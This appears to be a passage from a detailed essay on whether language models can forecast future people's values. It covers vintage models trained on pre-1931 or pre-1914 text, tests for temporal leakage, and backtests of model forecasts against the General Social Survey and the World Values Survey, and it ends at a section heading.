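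This method is almost free of leakage, although a developer's stated cutoff can differ from the real one and some developers state none. But the longest horizon here is about ten months. Opinion on most subjects moves little in that time, so a forecast of "no change" is hard to improve on, and a model that cannot predict how values change can still come close to the survey results. An older model such as GPT-2, whose data ends in December 2017, would allow more than eight years, but it is weak by current standards. The council wants a forecast 34 years ahead, and it could not test a 2026 model over that horizon until 2060.

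### Training a model only on old text

A vintage model avoids the wait because its training text ends decades ago. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, the largest vintage model its developers knew of when they released it. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The developers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They chose that cutoff because American copyright on such works has expired. The cutoff also suits a backtest because Gallup began polling Americans in 1935, so a researcher could compare talkie's forecasts with polls taken five to ninety years after its training text ends.

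It is difficult to make sure that the text is old. Levine and colleagues discarded documents in which a program found sequences of words that would be out of place before 1931, but some later text still got through. When a user asks who was US president in 1936, talkie names Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and lists laws from the New Deal. It also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from misdated documents or from old books with modern introductions and footnotes.

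Scanning old pages can also let in later knowledge, because modern AI transcription tools sometimes insert modern facts. The developers therefore avoided these tools. Conventional scanning software makes so many errors that a model trained on its output reaches only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raises this to 70%.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. The team trained it on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of which came from books in Harvard's library. They dated the books by the library's records and removed ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses. But the recorded date for a journal may be the year of its first issue, so the 1964 volume of a journal founded in 1890 can pass the filter.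 TypewriterLM could describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the team traced both leaks to this flaw.

Dating texts is even harder when there are no records. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose training texts were supposed to stop at 1840. Liu initially assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557.

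Vintage models are also weak. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same design and computing power, and the twin did better on standard tests. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 closed about half of the gap. In Luo and colleagues' comparison on easy school science questions, talkie answered 56% correctly, TypewriterLM 43%, the largest version of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) 51%, and a small modern model 77%. If talkie did badly in a backtest, the cause might be its general weakness, and a stronger model with the same cutoff might do well.

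Levine and colleagues planned a much larger version for the summer of 2026 and estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text. The larger version does not seem to have appeared. In June, the talkie collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face held only 13-billion-parameter models, and in September their announcement still described the larger model as a plan.

### Looking for leaks

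One way to test for leakage is to measure how surprising a model finds descriptions of events:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

If a model gives a description of an event a probability of 1 in 1,024, the description's surprisal is 10 bits. Dividing surprisal by the description's length makes long and short descriptions comparable. The result should on average be higher if the model's training data didn't cover the event.

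Levine and colleagues applied this to nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Talkie's surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found that surprisal rose around the cutoffs of several vintage models but stayed roughly flat for a modern model.

A rise like this shows that a model was trained on much less text about later events, but it can't show that there was none. In Liu's model, surprise was about 38% higher for accounts of events after 1840 than for accounts of events up to 1820, relative to a modern model. But when Liu searched the training text for signs of later material that the cleaning rules had not checked for, he found at least four whole books written after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of Liu's tests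 on the model itself had revealed this material.

Luo and colleagues also asked models directly about 1,744 of their events and had a modern model judge the answers. The table uses their lenient standard, which accepts an answer that adds correct information to what the question contains, even if it doesn't give the right year.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff recalled | Events after the cutoff recalled |
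|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational version | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best conversational version on exact recall | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, appears free of later knowledge only because it recalls almost nothing. Even so, it produces the modern phrase "Digitized by Google".

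The small numbers in the last column probably understate how much leaked, because a model can't describe every event in its training text. TypewriterLM can describe only 20.3% of the earlier events, so it would presumably describe at most that share of any later events that had leaked. It can describe 0.6% of the later events, and dividing that by 20.3% suggests that information about roughly 3% of them got into its training text. The same calculation gives about 2% for talkie. Both figures are rough minimums, since leaked events probably appear in fewer documents and are harder to recall.

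These tests all look for knowledge of events, but a backtest of attitudes also has to keep out later values. Luo and colleagues note that leaked values are hard to detect. A 1975 preface that praises a Victorian heroine for her independence may mention no datable event, so a quiz about presidents or wars would not expose it.

### Modern views from later training

Modern values can also enter a model after it has been trained on old text. After this first training, the model only continues whatever text it receives. To make it hold a conversation, developers train it further, usually with examples or ratings from a modern model.

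For talkie, this training began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias from the period. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated how well talkie followed instructions, and further training favoured the answers it rated higher. Talkie's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the developers trained talkie on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They accept that this makes its behaviour less true to the period. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles after the process.

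A shift in opinions would be harder to spot in a model from 1930 than a listicle. If Claude also slightly preferred opinions that sound reasonable in 2026, Talkie's answers about married women's work would drift towards those that later polls recorded, and the drift would look like accurate prediction in a backtest.

Luo and colleagues took a stricter approach with TypewriterLM. Each answer in its conversational training data uses only words from a particular pre-1914 passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A modern model wrote some of the questions but added no vocabulary of its own to the answers. The better of the two versions followed instructions about as well as other vintage models trained with less restricted help from modern ones. A researcher can also skip conversational training and have the raw model complete sentences.

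### Whether a model can answer from a particular place and time

A backtest assumes that the model starts from a particular time and place, such as America in 1930. A 1930 cutoff doesn't guarantee this, because most of the model's training text is older than that. The Decoder reports in *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026* that talkie predicted steamships linking London and New York in ten days, although the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five.

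*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can answer from a specified position in the past. It has 866 questions about English-language settings between 1831 and 1930, with answers from 187 texts of the period. Each question comes with a description of who is supposed to be answering. For example, a model is asked how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and has to answer as the Indian physician and nationalist Baman Das Basu might have in 1922. In the real passage, Basu credits Indians themselves with introducing it. A wrong option, which credits Macaulay, comes from a British colonial report of 1882, so it is also authentic to the period but doesn't fit Basu's position.

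For open-ended writing, a modern model compared each answer with real passages and imitations of varying quality. The researchers scaled the scores so that a real passage averages 90. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, GPT-6 Astra 71.4, and talkie's conversational version 32.9. The descriptions appear to guide the models, because GPT-5.4's score fell from 68 to 54 when the researchers swapped them between questions.

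The best models can therefore adopt a historical perspective to some extent, but they overdo it. Their Victorian characters say "thee" and "thou" where real Victorians would not, and their female characters are exaggeratedly pious. This tendency could also distort a backtest of attitudes, since a model that exaggerates the piety of 1884 starts its forecast from the wrong baseline.

The best-performing models also know what happened afterwards. Underwood and colleagues suggest that convincing historical chatbots may come from having models reason about what they know rather than from withholding later knowledge. That may work in a classroom, but a model that uses later history to imitate 1930 is no use in a backtest.

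Talkie did better when the researchers had it score existing answers instead of writing its own. They measured the probability each model gave to the real answer and to false or anachronistic ones. On the open-ended questions, talkie's raw version gave the highest probability to a real answer 25% of the time, compared with 14% for its modern twin. Training on old text evidently brings a model closer to how people of the period wrote, though talkie still gave the highest probability to a wrong answer three times out of four.

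Another problem is that a model can learn only from surviving print, which over-represents people who could write, publish and have their work preserved. A good poll includes farmhands and domestic servants, who seldom wrote for the newspapers. A vintage model could therefore capture the opinions in its training text perfectly and still misjudge the public of 1936.

### An experiment with talkie, and eight old polls

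In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used talkie to study how people today see the past. They chose a vintage model partly because Gao and colleagues had found that prompted cutoffs fail on indirect questions. Their 240 participants first rated how much people today and people about 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. Then about half talked with talkie and the rest with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and everyone tried to predict how their model would complete sentences such as "The death penalty for a person who has committed murder is". Afterwards, the participants repeated the ratings.

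Many people believe that morals have declined, although long-running surveys suggest otherwise. On a seven-point scale, the perceived decline over 100 years shrank by 0.87 points among participants who had talked with talkie and by 0.08 among those who had not. Like Maruyama's project, the experiment measured a change in living people. The sentences came from old survey questions, but the scores measured how well participants predicted the model, not how well the model matched the surveys.

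Yakura and colleagues set out four conditions for drawing conclusions from such experiments, and all four apply to backtests. The training text has to support whatever the researchers say the model represents. The cutoff has to hold for everything that produces the answers, including prompts and search tools. The answers should not be products of the researchers' choices about wording and selection. These choices matter more than one might expect; talkie, for example, treated "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as being about childbirth until the researchers added "deliberately". Finally, the comparison model should differ as little as possible except in its cutoff. Talkie's modern twin would meet this condition much better than GPT-5.5, which differs from talkie in almost everything. In a backtest, the difference between the scores of talkie and its twin would give a rough estimate of how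 much scores benefit from later knowledge.

Yakura and colleagues state that talking with such a model does not establish what people of the period believed. They do report one comparison with real opinion, using eight of their sentences that came from Gallup questions first asked between 1936 and 1969. Talkie's usual verdict was on the same side as the public's answer for five of the eight. Without the abortion sentence, for which the poll had asked about a specific case, the count is five of seven.

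This is weak evidence, because coin tosses would match at least five of eight 36% of the time. It is also not a backtest, since Talkie gave its own verdicts and nobody asked it to predict what people would think in 1936 or 1969. Even eight matches might have shown only that opinion had stayed on the same side since 1930.

No one seems to have published a full backtest of a vintage model against polls taken after its cutoff. One obstacle is that national polling began after talkie's cutoff, so there is no earlier survey from which to predict "no change since the last survey". A researcher could put the 1936 result into talkie's prompt and ask about 1969, which would in effect move the cutoff for that question to 1936.

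Another option is to use models with later cutoffs. Luo and colleagues mention several families of models, built mainly for finance research, with a separate version for each year's cutoff between 2000 and 2024. Researchers could test the 2000 version against surveys from 2024, a horizon of 24 years, using surveys from the 1990s as a baseline. However, the largest of these models has only 4 billion parameters.

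## What tests on past populations have found

Nobody seems to have run that 24-year test either. The closest published backtest of attitudes is a preprint by Ghenis (2026), *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*. It uses the General Social Survey, which Park and colleagues also used for living Americans.

### Forecasting American opinion from 2010 to 2024

For each of 16 survey questions, Ghenis gave OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct the past results as a list of years and percentages ending in 2010, and asked for the percentage in 2024. Each percentage was the share of Americans who gave what Ghenis coded as the liberal answer. The forecasts missed by 6.4 points on average, compared with 9.2 points for assuming no change since 2010.

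| Share of Americans who | 2010 | Forecast for 2024 | Survey in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| think marijuana should be legal | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| think the country spends too little on health | 60% | 80% | 74% |
| support abortion for any reason | 44% | 46% | 60% |
| think the country spends too little on racial issues | 34% | 37% | 51% |
| oppose the death penalty | 32% | 30% | 40% |
| think people can be trusted | 33% | 31% | 25% |

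The model was much better at predicting which way opinion would move than how far. Opinion moved on 15 of the 16 questions, and the median forecast covered only a quarter of the movement. The questions on health spending and marijuana, where the model did expect large changes, account for almost half of its advantage over a forecast of no change.

The model predicted the direction of change only slightly better than a rule that always predicts a rise in the share giving the liberal answer. Ghenis reports that 15 of the 16 directions were right, but the results table lists two as wrong. Opposition to the death penalty rose when the model expected a fall, and the share of people who call themselves liberal stayed at 29% when the model expected 31%. The model was therefore right on 14 of the 15 questions on which opinion moved. The share giving the liberal answer rose on 13 of those 15, so always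 predicting a rise would have scored only one fewer.

For these 16 questions, Ghenis compares the model only with a baseline of "no change". A straight line through the earlier results would have been harder to beat. Ghenis claims elsewhere in the paper that language models outperform such methods by a factor of 2.2.

Temporal leakage may also have contaminated the results, as Ghenis accepts, because the model's training data ran to September 2021 and so covered about 11 of the 14 years it was supposed to forecast. Some of the forecasts suggest that the model made little use of that data. It forecast that 37% of Americans in 2024 would think the country spent too little on racial issues, although 56% already thought so by 2018. Leakage may still have helped on other questions, but the test can't show which ones.

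### The reversal in 2024

Ghenis separately examined a question that is not among the 16, whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are "not wrong at all". For this question, Ghenis tested GPT-4o on a survey conducted between April and December 2024. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so it could not have included the results.

The prompt described GPT-4o as a social scientist in 2021 and listed earlier results, which rose from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o forecast 69% for 2024, with a range of 66% to 72% that was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the answer. The survey found 55%, so the forecast missed by 14 points, twice the error of repeating the 2021 figure. On marijuana, the other question that Ghenis reports for this test, GPT-4o forecast 73%, with a range of 70% to 76%. The survey found 68.5%, which was also outside the range.

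Two questions make a very small test, but the changes in opinion are still instructive because no single explanation would have predicted them all. Support for abortion for any reason kept rising, from 56% in 2021 to 60% in 2024, while support for more spending on racial issues fell from 56% in 2022 to 51%. Acceptance of same-sex relations fell among Democrats, independents and Republicans, and in every age group. Among people under 30, it fell from 79% to 69%.

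Acceptance among young adults fell by 10 points in three years, far too fast for births and deaths to explain. This matters for simulating future people because a tempting way to forecast the values of 2060 is to assume that older generations will die and today's young adults will keep their views. That method would have predicted a slow rise in acceptance after 2021, because the young were the most accepting group.

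Some of the fall may come from changes in the survey's method. The General Social Survey sent interviewers to people's homes until the pandemic, mixed several methods in 2021, and has relied mainly on web questionnaires since 2022. People may be franker about sensitive subjects when no interviewer is present, and Ghenis did not adjust for this. But acceptance was still 61% in 2022, so most of the fall came between two surveys that, according to Ghenis, used the same method.

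Gallup also found that the share of Americans who consider same-sex relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023. In his blog post *Backlash of Homophobia?* (2023), Allen Downey doubts that this was a long-term reversal, partly because the figures vary from year to year. Ghenis makes a similar argument about the 2024 result, which is higher than any the survey found before 2018. Ghenis proposes that forecasters focus less on particular dates and more on what people would value under stated conditions, such as material abundance and time to deliberate.

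Acceptance may recover, as Downey and Ghenis predict. But if a forecaster treats every rise as the trend and every fall as noise, no survey can count as evidence against the forecast. Replacing dates with loosely defined conditions such as abundance makes the forecast even harder to refute. A council that had used the 69% forecast for a decision in 2024 would have relied on a figure that was wrong by 14 points, whatever happens by 2040.

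### Confidence, and forecasts for 2100

Ghenis also tested whether GPT-4o's confidence was justified. For 17 questions, the model gave five percentiles of its forecast for the 2024 survey result, from the 10th to the 90th. The result should have fallen between the 10th and 90th percentiles 80% of the time, but it did so for only 10 of the 17 questions (59%). The narrower ranges that should have contained half of the results contained 47% of them. GPT-4o therefore judged ordinary errors fairly well but underestimated the chance of large ones. The sample is small, although a well-calibrated forecaster would do this badly on 17 unrelated questions only about 4% of the time.

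Ghenis then calculated that the ranges needed to be 21% wider and applied this correction to forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The figures in brackets are the corrected 80% ranges.

| Share of Americans who | 2024 survey | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept same-sex relations | 55% | 66% (57–75) | 75% (64–86) | 80% (69–91) |
| think marijuana should be legal | 68% | 72% (57–87) | 80% (57–103) | 80% (57–103) |
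| support abortion for any reason | 60% | 60% (51–69) | 60% (42–78) | 60% (37–83) |
| oppose the death penalty | 40% | 42% (33–51) | 45% (34–56) | 55% (32–78) |
| think people can be trusted | 25% | 28% (21–35) | 27% (18–36) | 27% (18–36) |

The range for marijuana reaches 103%, which is impossible. The ranges for marijuana and trust are each the same for 2100 as for 2050, so the model added no uncertainty for the second half of the century. Ghenis chose the 21% correction to fit the 2024 results, which leaves no other results to check it against, and nothing suggests that a correction for a three-year forecast is large enough for a 76-year one.

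Ghenis calls these figures registered predictions and warns against treating them as reliable. Their advantage over a simulated nurse's opinion is that each applies to a specific population, question and date. The prediction for same-sex relations could prove wrong as early as 2030, because the 2024 result was already below the range predicted for 2030.

### Knowing where a country is and how it got there

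Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested newer models on many more populations. They used the World Values Survey, which has questioned people around the world in successive waves, and chose 40 countries surveyed at least three times between about 1999 and 2023.

The researchers placed every country on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and participation. A country's answers to ten sets of questions determine its position, and repeated surveys show how that position changes. Four language models then estimated what percentage of a country's people would choose each answer, and the researchers plotted these estimates on the same map.

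This allowed two tests. One is of snapshot alignment, which is how accurately a model places a population's values at one recent date. Daryani and colleagues measured this as the distance between the model's position for a country and the country's position in the latest survey. The other is of change alignment, which is how well a model reproduces the direction, size and timing of a change in a population's values.

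When the prompt named a country but no year, the models matched the latest survey well, with an average distance of 0.15 to 0.24 units. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, and answers to a prompt that named no country were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the survey results. The average error varied by country, from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand.

However, the models' answers for each country were somewhat out of date. Among the 36 countries whose survey results had changed appreciably, the survey closest to a model's answer was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference.

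| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the latest survey | 0.177 | 0.153 | 0.193 | 0.238 |
| Average lag behind the latest survey | 7.0 years | 4.5 years | 6.0 years | 4.7 years |
| Median share of real change reproduced, in ten countries with a clear direction | 45% | 56% | 58% | 68% |
| Timing signal | +0.085 | +0.123 | +0.049 | +0.003 |
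| Reversals reproduced, out of six | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

To study change, the researchers gave the models the country and year of each survey and compared the models' paths with the real ones. In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey, every model understated the change. In the four countries that had hardly moved, the models overstated it. The real median movement there was 0.097 units, while the models moved these countries by 0.113 to 0.170. Four countries are too few to establish a pattern, but these opposite errors may mean that the models apply the same moderate trend to every country.

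Direction scores don't show whether the models can predict changes specific to each country. The overall direction of change they predicted was within 90 degrees of the actual direction for 83% to 92% of countries, but nearly all the countries had moved towards secular and self-expression values. A model that predicted this shift for every country would score well without using any information about individual countries.

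Daryani and colleagues therefore tested whether the models reproduced the timing of each change. Suppose a country became more secular between 2005 and 2012, which moves it up the map, and then shifted towards self-expression between 2012 and 2017, which moves it right. The researchers compared each step in a model's path with the real step by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. A model that also moves the country up and then right scores 1. If the researchers swap its two steps, each is at a right angle to the real one and the score falls to 0. A model that moves the country diagonally up and right in both periods scores 0.71 in either order, because it captures the general direction but not the timing.

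The timing signal is the score in the true order minus the average score after shuffling. It was clearly above zero for Gemini, barely above zero for Claude, and indistinguishable from zero for GPT and Qwen. GPT's signal was also distinguishable from zero in the 14 countries with four surveys, which give the test more steps to shuffle. Without nine countries that had incomplete data, only Gemini's signal was still distinguishable from zero. Qwen came closest to the real size of the changes, but its timing signal was indistinguishable from zero in every version of the test. Because the test ignores the length of each step, even Gemini's result doesn't show that it distinguished periods of fast change from periods of slow change.

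Reversals were harder still for the models to reproduce. In six countries (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe), values had moved one way and then turned sharply back. Four models each simulated all six countries, and in seven of the 24 cases the simulated values turned sharply at the right survey. In only four of those seven did they also move at least half as far as the real values around the turn. Claude's simulated values for Zimbabwe turned almost straight back at the right time but moved only 19% as far as the real ones.

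### What poor recall implies about the future

The study tests how well a model can reconstruct a known past when prompted, not how well it can forecast. The surveys ended in 2023 and the models date from 2026, so the models' training text could have included the survey results, articles about them and histories of the countries concerned.

A perfect score would have meant little, because the models could have produced it from memory alone. The failures are more informative, because they occurred even though the models may have seen the answers in training.

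The failures count more against some forecasting methods than others. Daryani and colleagues point out that a model may contain information about the past that a simple instruction does not elicit. In Ghenis's test, the prompt included the earlier figures, so the model could extend a series without having to recall one. A model that is bad at reconstructing Zimbabwe in 2012 from memory could still be good at this.

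The failures are most relevant to the town council's method of naming a year and asking for an answer. If prompts for 1999 and 2020 produce answers that are too similar, a prompt for 2060 will probably produce answers too close to those of the recent past, shifted somewhat in the direction most societies have been moving. The simulated nurse of 2060 may mention a flood in 2051 but otherwise hold the opinions of a nurse from about 2020.

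### Predicting the next survey from the last one

A researcher can supply a population's earlier answers instead of relying on a model's memory. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, fine-tuned models on General Social Survey data from 1972 to 2021 and used them to fill in answers the survey had not collected, including answers to questions it had not asked in certain years. Filling in a missing year is easier than forecasting, because real answers often exist from both before and after it.

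In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) attempted something closer to a forecast. They divided World Values Survey respondents into 28 Chinese and 23 American groups by sex, age, education and income, and took the most common answer in each group. They then fine-tuned models on how these answers had changed between the surveys of about 2006 and 2012. To test the models, they gave them each group's answer from one survey and asked for its answer in the next, going from 2012 to 2018 in China and from 2011 to 2017 in the United States. In the fullest version, the prompt also included a summary of how three relevant news events might have affected opinion.

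The scores rose with each addition. They run from 0 to 100, with partial credit for near misses on questions that use a ten-point scale. On Chinese questions that had appeared in the fine-tuning data, Qwen3-14B scored 60 when given only the group's description, 71 after fine-tuning with the earlier answers, and 82 with the events as well. The corresponding scores for GLM4-9B on American questions were 54, 76 and 80.

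These numbers do not show that the models can predict change, because Pi and colleagues do not report the score for repeating the previous answer. The model that received only a description had no previous answer to repeat, so it is a weak baseline. Repeating the previous answer might score very well, because a group's most common answer can stay the same while opinion moves a long way. If agreement with a statement falls from 70% to 55%, the most common answer is still "agree". Some of the groups were also tiny, including one with eight or nine Americans in each survey, where one or two people could change the most common answer.

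The models' training data may also have included the outcome, because developers released all five fine-tuned models years after the target surveys. Even without leakage, the news events would give the models an advantage over a real forecaster. The American events came from 2012 to 2016, after the survey that supplied the earlier answers, so somebody forecasting in 2011 could not have known them. The result is better described as an estimate of how opinion would change given certain events. The council could ask for the same kind of estimate for 2060, but it would have to invent the events.

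It is also unclear whether the events helped much. In a comparison without fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B scored 67 on the Chinese questions with no events, 72 with well-chosen events and 50 with random ones. Well-chosen events therefore added 5 points, and most of the 22-point gap between well-chosen and random events came from irrelevant news lowering the score.

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, asked whether larger models would solve such problems. One of their tests used Americans' Changing Lives, a study that questioned the same people six times between 1986 and 2019. The models predicted a person's 2019 answer from their earlier ones. For example, a person might have said they talked to friends and relatives by telephone two or three times a week in 1989 and 1994, and once a day in 2001 and 2011.

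The best of 35 models, Yi 1.5 34B, chose the right answer 65% of the time. Ziems and colleagues estimate that another 5 percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power, and that accuracy would level off at about 77% however large the models became. With scale, models improve much faster at simulating opinion at a single date. The models' best match to World Values Survey answers was worse for Myanmar than for any other country tested, but the same method suggests that about 83 times as much computing power would close the gap.

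These projections extend a trend far beyond the models that produced it, and they concern models without the later training that teaches them to reason or follow instructions, so current systems may do better. The 65% is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often people gave the same answer in 2019 as in 2011. If 70% of them did, copying their 2011 answers would have been more accurate than the best model.

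Following the same people over time also differs from following a population whose members change. The participants in Americans' Changing Lives were eight years older in 2019 than in 2011, so a model could do well by using general patterns in how people change with age. The council's nurse, who will be 30 in 2060, has no earlier answers for a model to extend.

### A pandemic and nine centuries

In two 2024 tests, researchers tried to predict newly formed attitudes. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) tested whether Americans' political division over COVID-19 was predictable from what liberals and conservatives already believed. It used GPT-3, whose training text ended in October 2019, just before the disease appeared.

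Each prompt began with a statement from a committed Republican or Democrat, explained that there was a pandemic, and raised one of 49 issues, such as whether masks should be mandatory. The researchers varied the wording to make 179 questions and had GPT-3 complete each one 500 times for each party. A second program scored every completion by how close its meaning was to phrases such as "good idea" and "bad idea". The simulated partisans differed in the same direction as real ones in 84% of cases.

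This is the cleanest success in the literature on predicting attitudes, because GPT-3's training text contained nothing about the pandemic, but it is a narrow one. Kozlowski and colleagues scored only which side was more favourable, so a 2-point gap counted the same as a 40-point gap. The prompts also stated that each issue was controversial, and the polls were taken soon after the training text ended.

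The obvious baseline is the rule that liberals support government precautions and conservatives oppose them. This rule would have done at least as well as GPT-3 on one important issue, because GPT-3 wrongly predicted that conservatives would be more supportive than liberals of requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that nobody could have relied on the rule in 2019, because psychologists have linked conservatism to fear of threats and contamination, and Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. That is a fair point about fear, but the vaccination question is about rules and mandates.

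GPT-3 also predicted that conservatives would fear the virus more than liberals would. When asked for reasons, simulated conservatives described a foreign biological weapon, while simulated liberals trusted scientists to deal with the problem. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that such errors may mark places where history departed from what earlier opinion implied. This is possible, since political leaders could have presented the virus as a foreign threat, but the model could also simply have been wrong. It got 35 of 37 established issues right, which is some reason to take the suggestion seriously but can't show which explanation is correct in any individual case.

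In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a far longer period. They fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 on texts from each century between the 13th and the 21st, and treated the models as stand-ins for people of those times. In one challenge, a learning method receives the preferences of successive centuries and has to produce a model whose values resemble those of later centuries. They measured values with 5,104 questions grouped into 19 dimensions, including several moral principles and general views of the world.

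The highest score on this challenge was 31.7, from a method that made no forecast and retrained on each century's preferences as they arrived. Two methods that extrapolated future preferences scored 31.3 and 30.1 with the same training technique. With a different training technique, an extrapolating method scored highest, but its score was lower, at 29.5. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

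A more serious problem is that the test includes no answers from real people. It uses one model to represent people of the 18th century and another for those of the 19th. Both models began as Llama 3, whose original training text also covered later centuries. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that these models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited degree. A learning method could therefore rank first by predicting how one version of Llama differs from another.

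### Levels, direction, size, timing, reversals and confidence

These studies measure different abilities, and a good result for one says little about the others.

| What the test measures | Main result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Level at a recent date | Models placed 40 countries fairly close to their latest survey (Daryani and colleagues) | The results may have been in the training text |
| Direction of change or of a political gap | 14 of 15 questions (Ghenis); 84% of pandemic cases (Kozlowski and colleagues) | Simple rules may do about as well |
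| Size of change | A median of 25% of the real change (Ghenis) and of 45% to 68% (Daryani and colleagues) | Different tasks, and models of different ages |
| Timing of change | One model of four passed every version of the test (Daryani and colleagues) | Most countries had only three surveys |
| Reversals | 4 of 24 reproduced (Daryani and colleagues); the fall in 2024 missed (Ghenis) | Six countries and one American question |
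| Confidence | 80% ranges contained 59% of results (Ghenis) | 17 questions over three years |

Models are best at predicting the level of opinion and the direction of change, but the council needs the least help with these. It can learn the current level from a poll of the town and guess the direction from earlier polls. A simulation of 2060 would be most useful for predicting how far opinion will move and whether it will reverse, but the evidence that models can predict either is poor.

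The models understated change in most of these tests. A council could try to correct for this, for instance by doubling the change a model predicts. Doubling would have improved many of the forecasts for 2010 to 2024, but it would have increased the errors in countries that had hardly changed. For same-sex relations in 2024, GPT-4o predicted a rise of 7 points from 62%, so doubling would have produced a forecast of 76% and an error of 21 points.

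## Whether success on past populations carries over to unborn ones

Suppose a later model did much better on these tests and predicted the size of past changes as well as their direction. To trust its forecast of the nurse's views, the council would still need an argument that leads from past populations to hers:

1. The method predicted past changes in people's attitudes.
2. The processes that drove those changes will also drive future ones.
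3. The new horizon is no harder than the one in the test.
4. So the method will predict the attitudes of future people.

The evidence so far supports the first premise mainly for the direction of change. The argument also assumes that the method succeeded because it captured the processes behind the changes, not because of temporal leakage.

Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. A simulation can likewise reproduce human behaviour without containing anything like its causes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the predictions of a model without a plausible mechanism are usually appropriate only as far as someone can check them against real outcomes.

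### How a population changes its mind

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage (Kiley and Vaisey 2020, *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*). Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. One explanation is cohort replacement, in which people keep the views they formed when young and opinion shifts as older generations die and younger ones grow up. The other is that people change their minds during their lives.

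Cohort replacement can change public opinion only slowly. If adult life lasts 60 years and all age groups are the same size, about one adult in 60 dies and is replaced each year. If 80% of the new adults accept something that only 40% of those who died accepted, acceptance rises by 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.7 points a year. A much faster rise requires people to change their minds.

Kiley and Vaisey compared the two explanations using panels in which the same adults answered the General Social Survey three times over four years. Suppose someone rates their agreement with a statement at 2 out of 5 in 2008 and at 4 in 2010. If people change their views for good, the best prediction for 2012 is 4, because the older answer no longer matters. If people have settled views and merely wobble around them, the best prediction is 3, the average of the two. The researchers fitted an equation that allows for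 a mixture:

expected third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here β measures how consistently people answer. The value of φ is 0.5 if views are settled and rises towards 1 as lasting change becomes more common.

People's answers to 183 questions asked between 2006 and 2014 were more consistent with settled views than with lasting change. Most changes in their answers were temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, in public behaviour such as churchgoing, and on high-profile issues.

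This favours cohort replacement, but the method misses change that moves everybody the same distance in the same direction, because the constant absorbs the shift and φ stays at 0.5. The fall in acceptance of same-sex relations by 2024 appeared in every age group and looks like that kind of change. Four years is also a short time in which to observe people changing. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six longer-running panels and points to growing evidence that attitudes shift after major life transitions. Even so, according to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, researchers have converged on the view that most attitudes show little lasting change in adulthood.

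Cohort replacement will certainly continue to 2060, because people will go on ageing and dying. But it only carries young people's values forward, so a forecaster still has to find out what those values are. The nurse will form hers in the 2030s and 2040s, under conditions nobody has observed yet.

### A mechanism that makes forecasts

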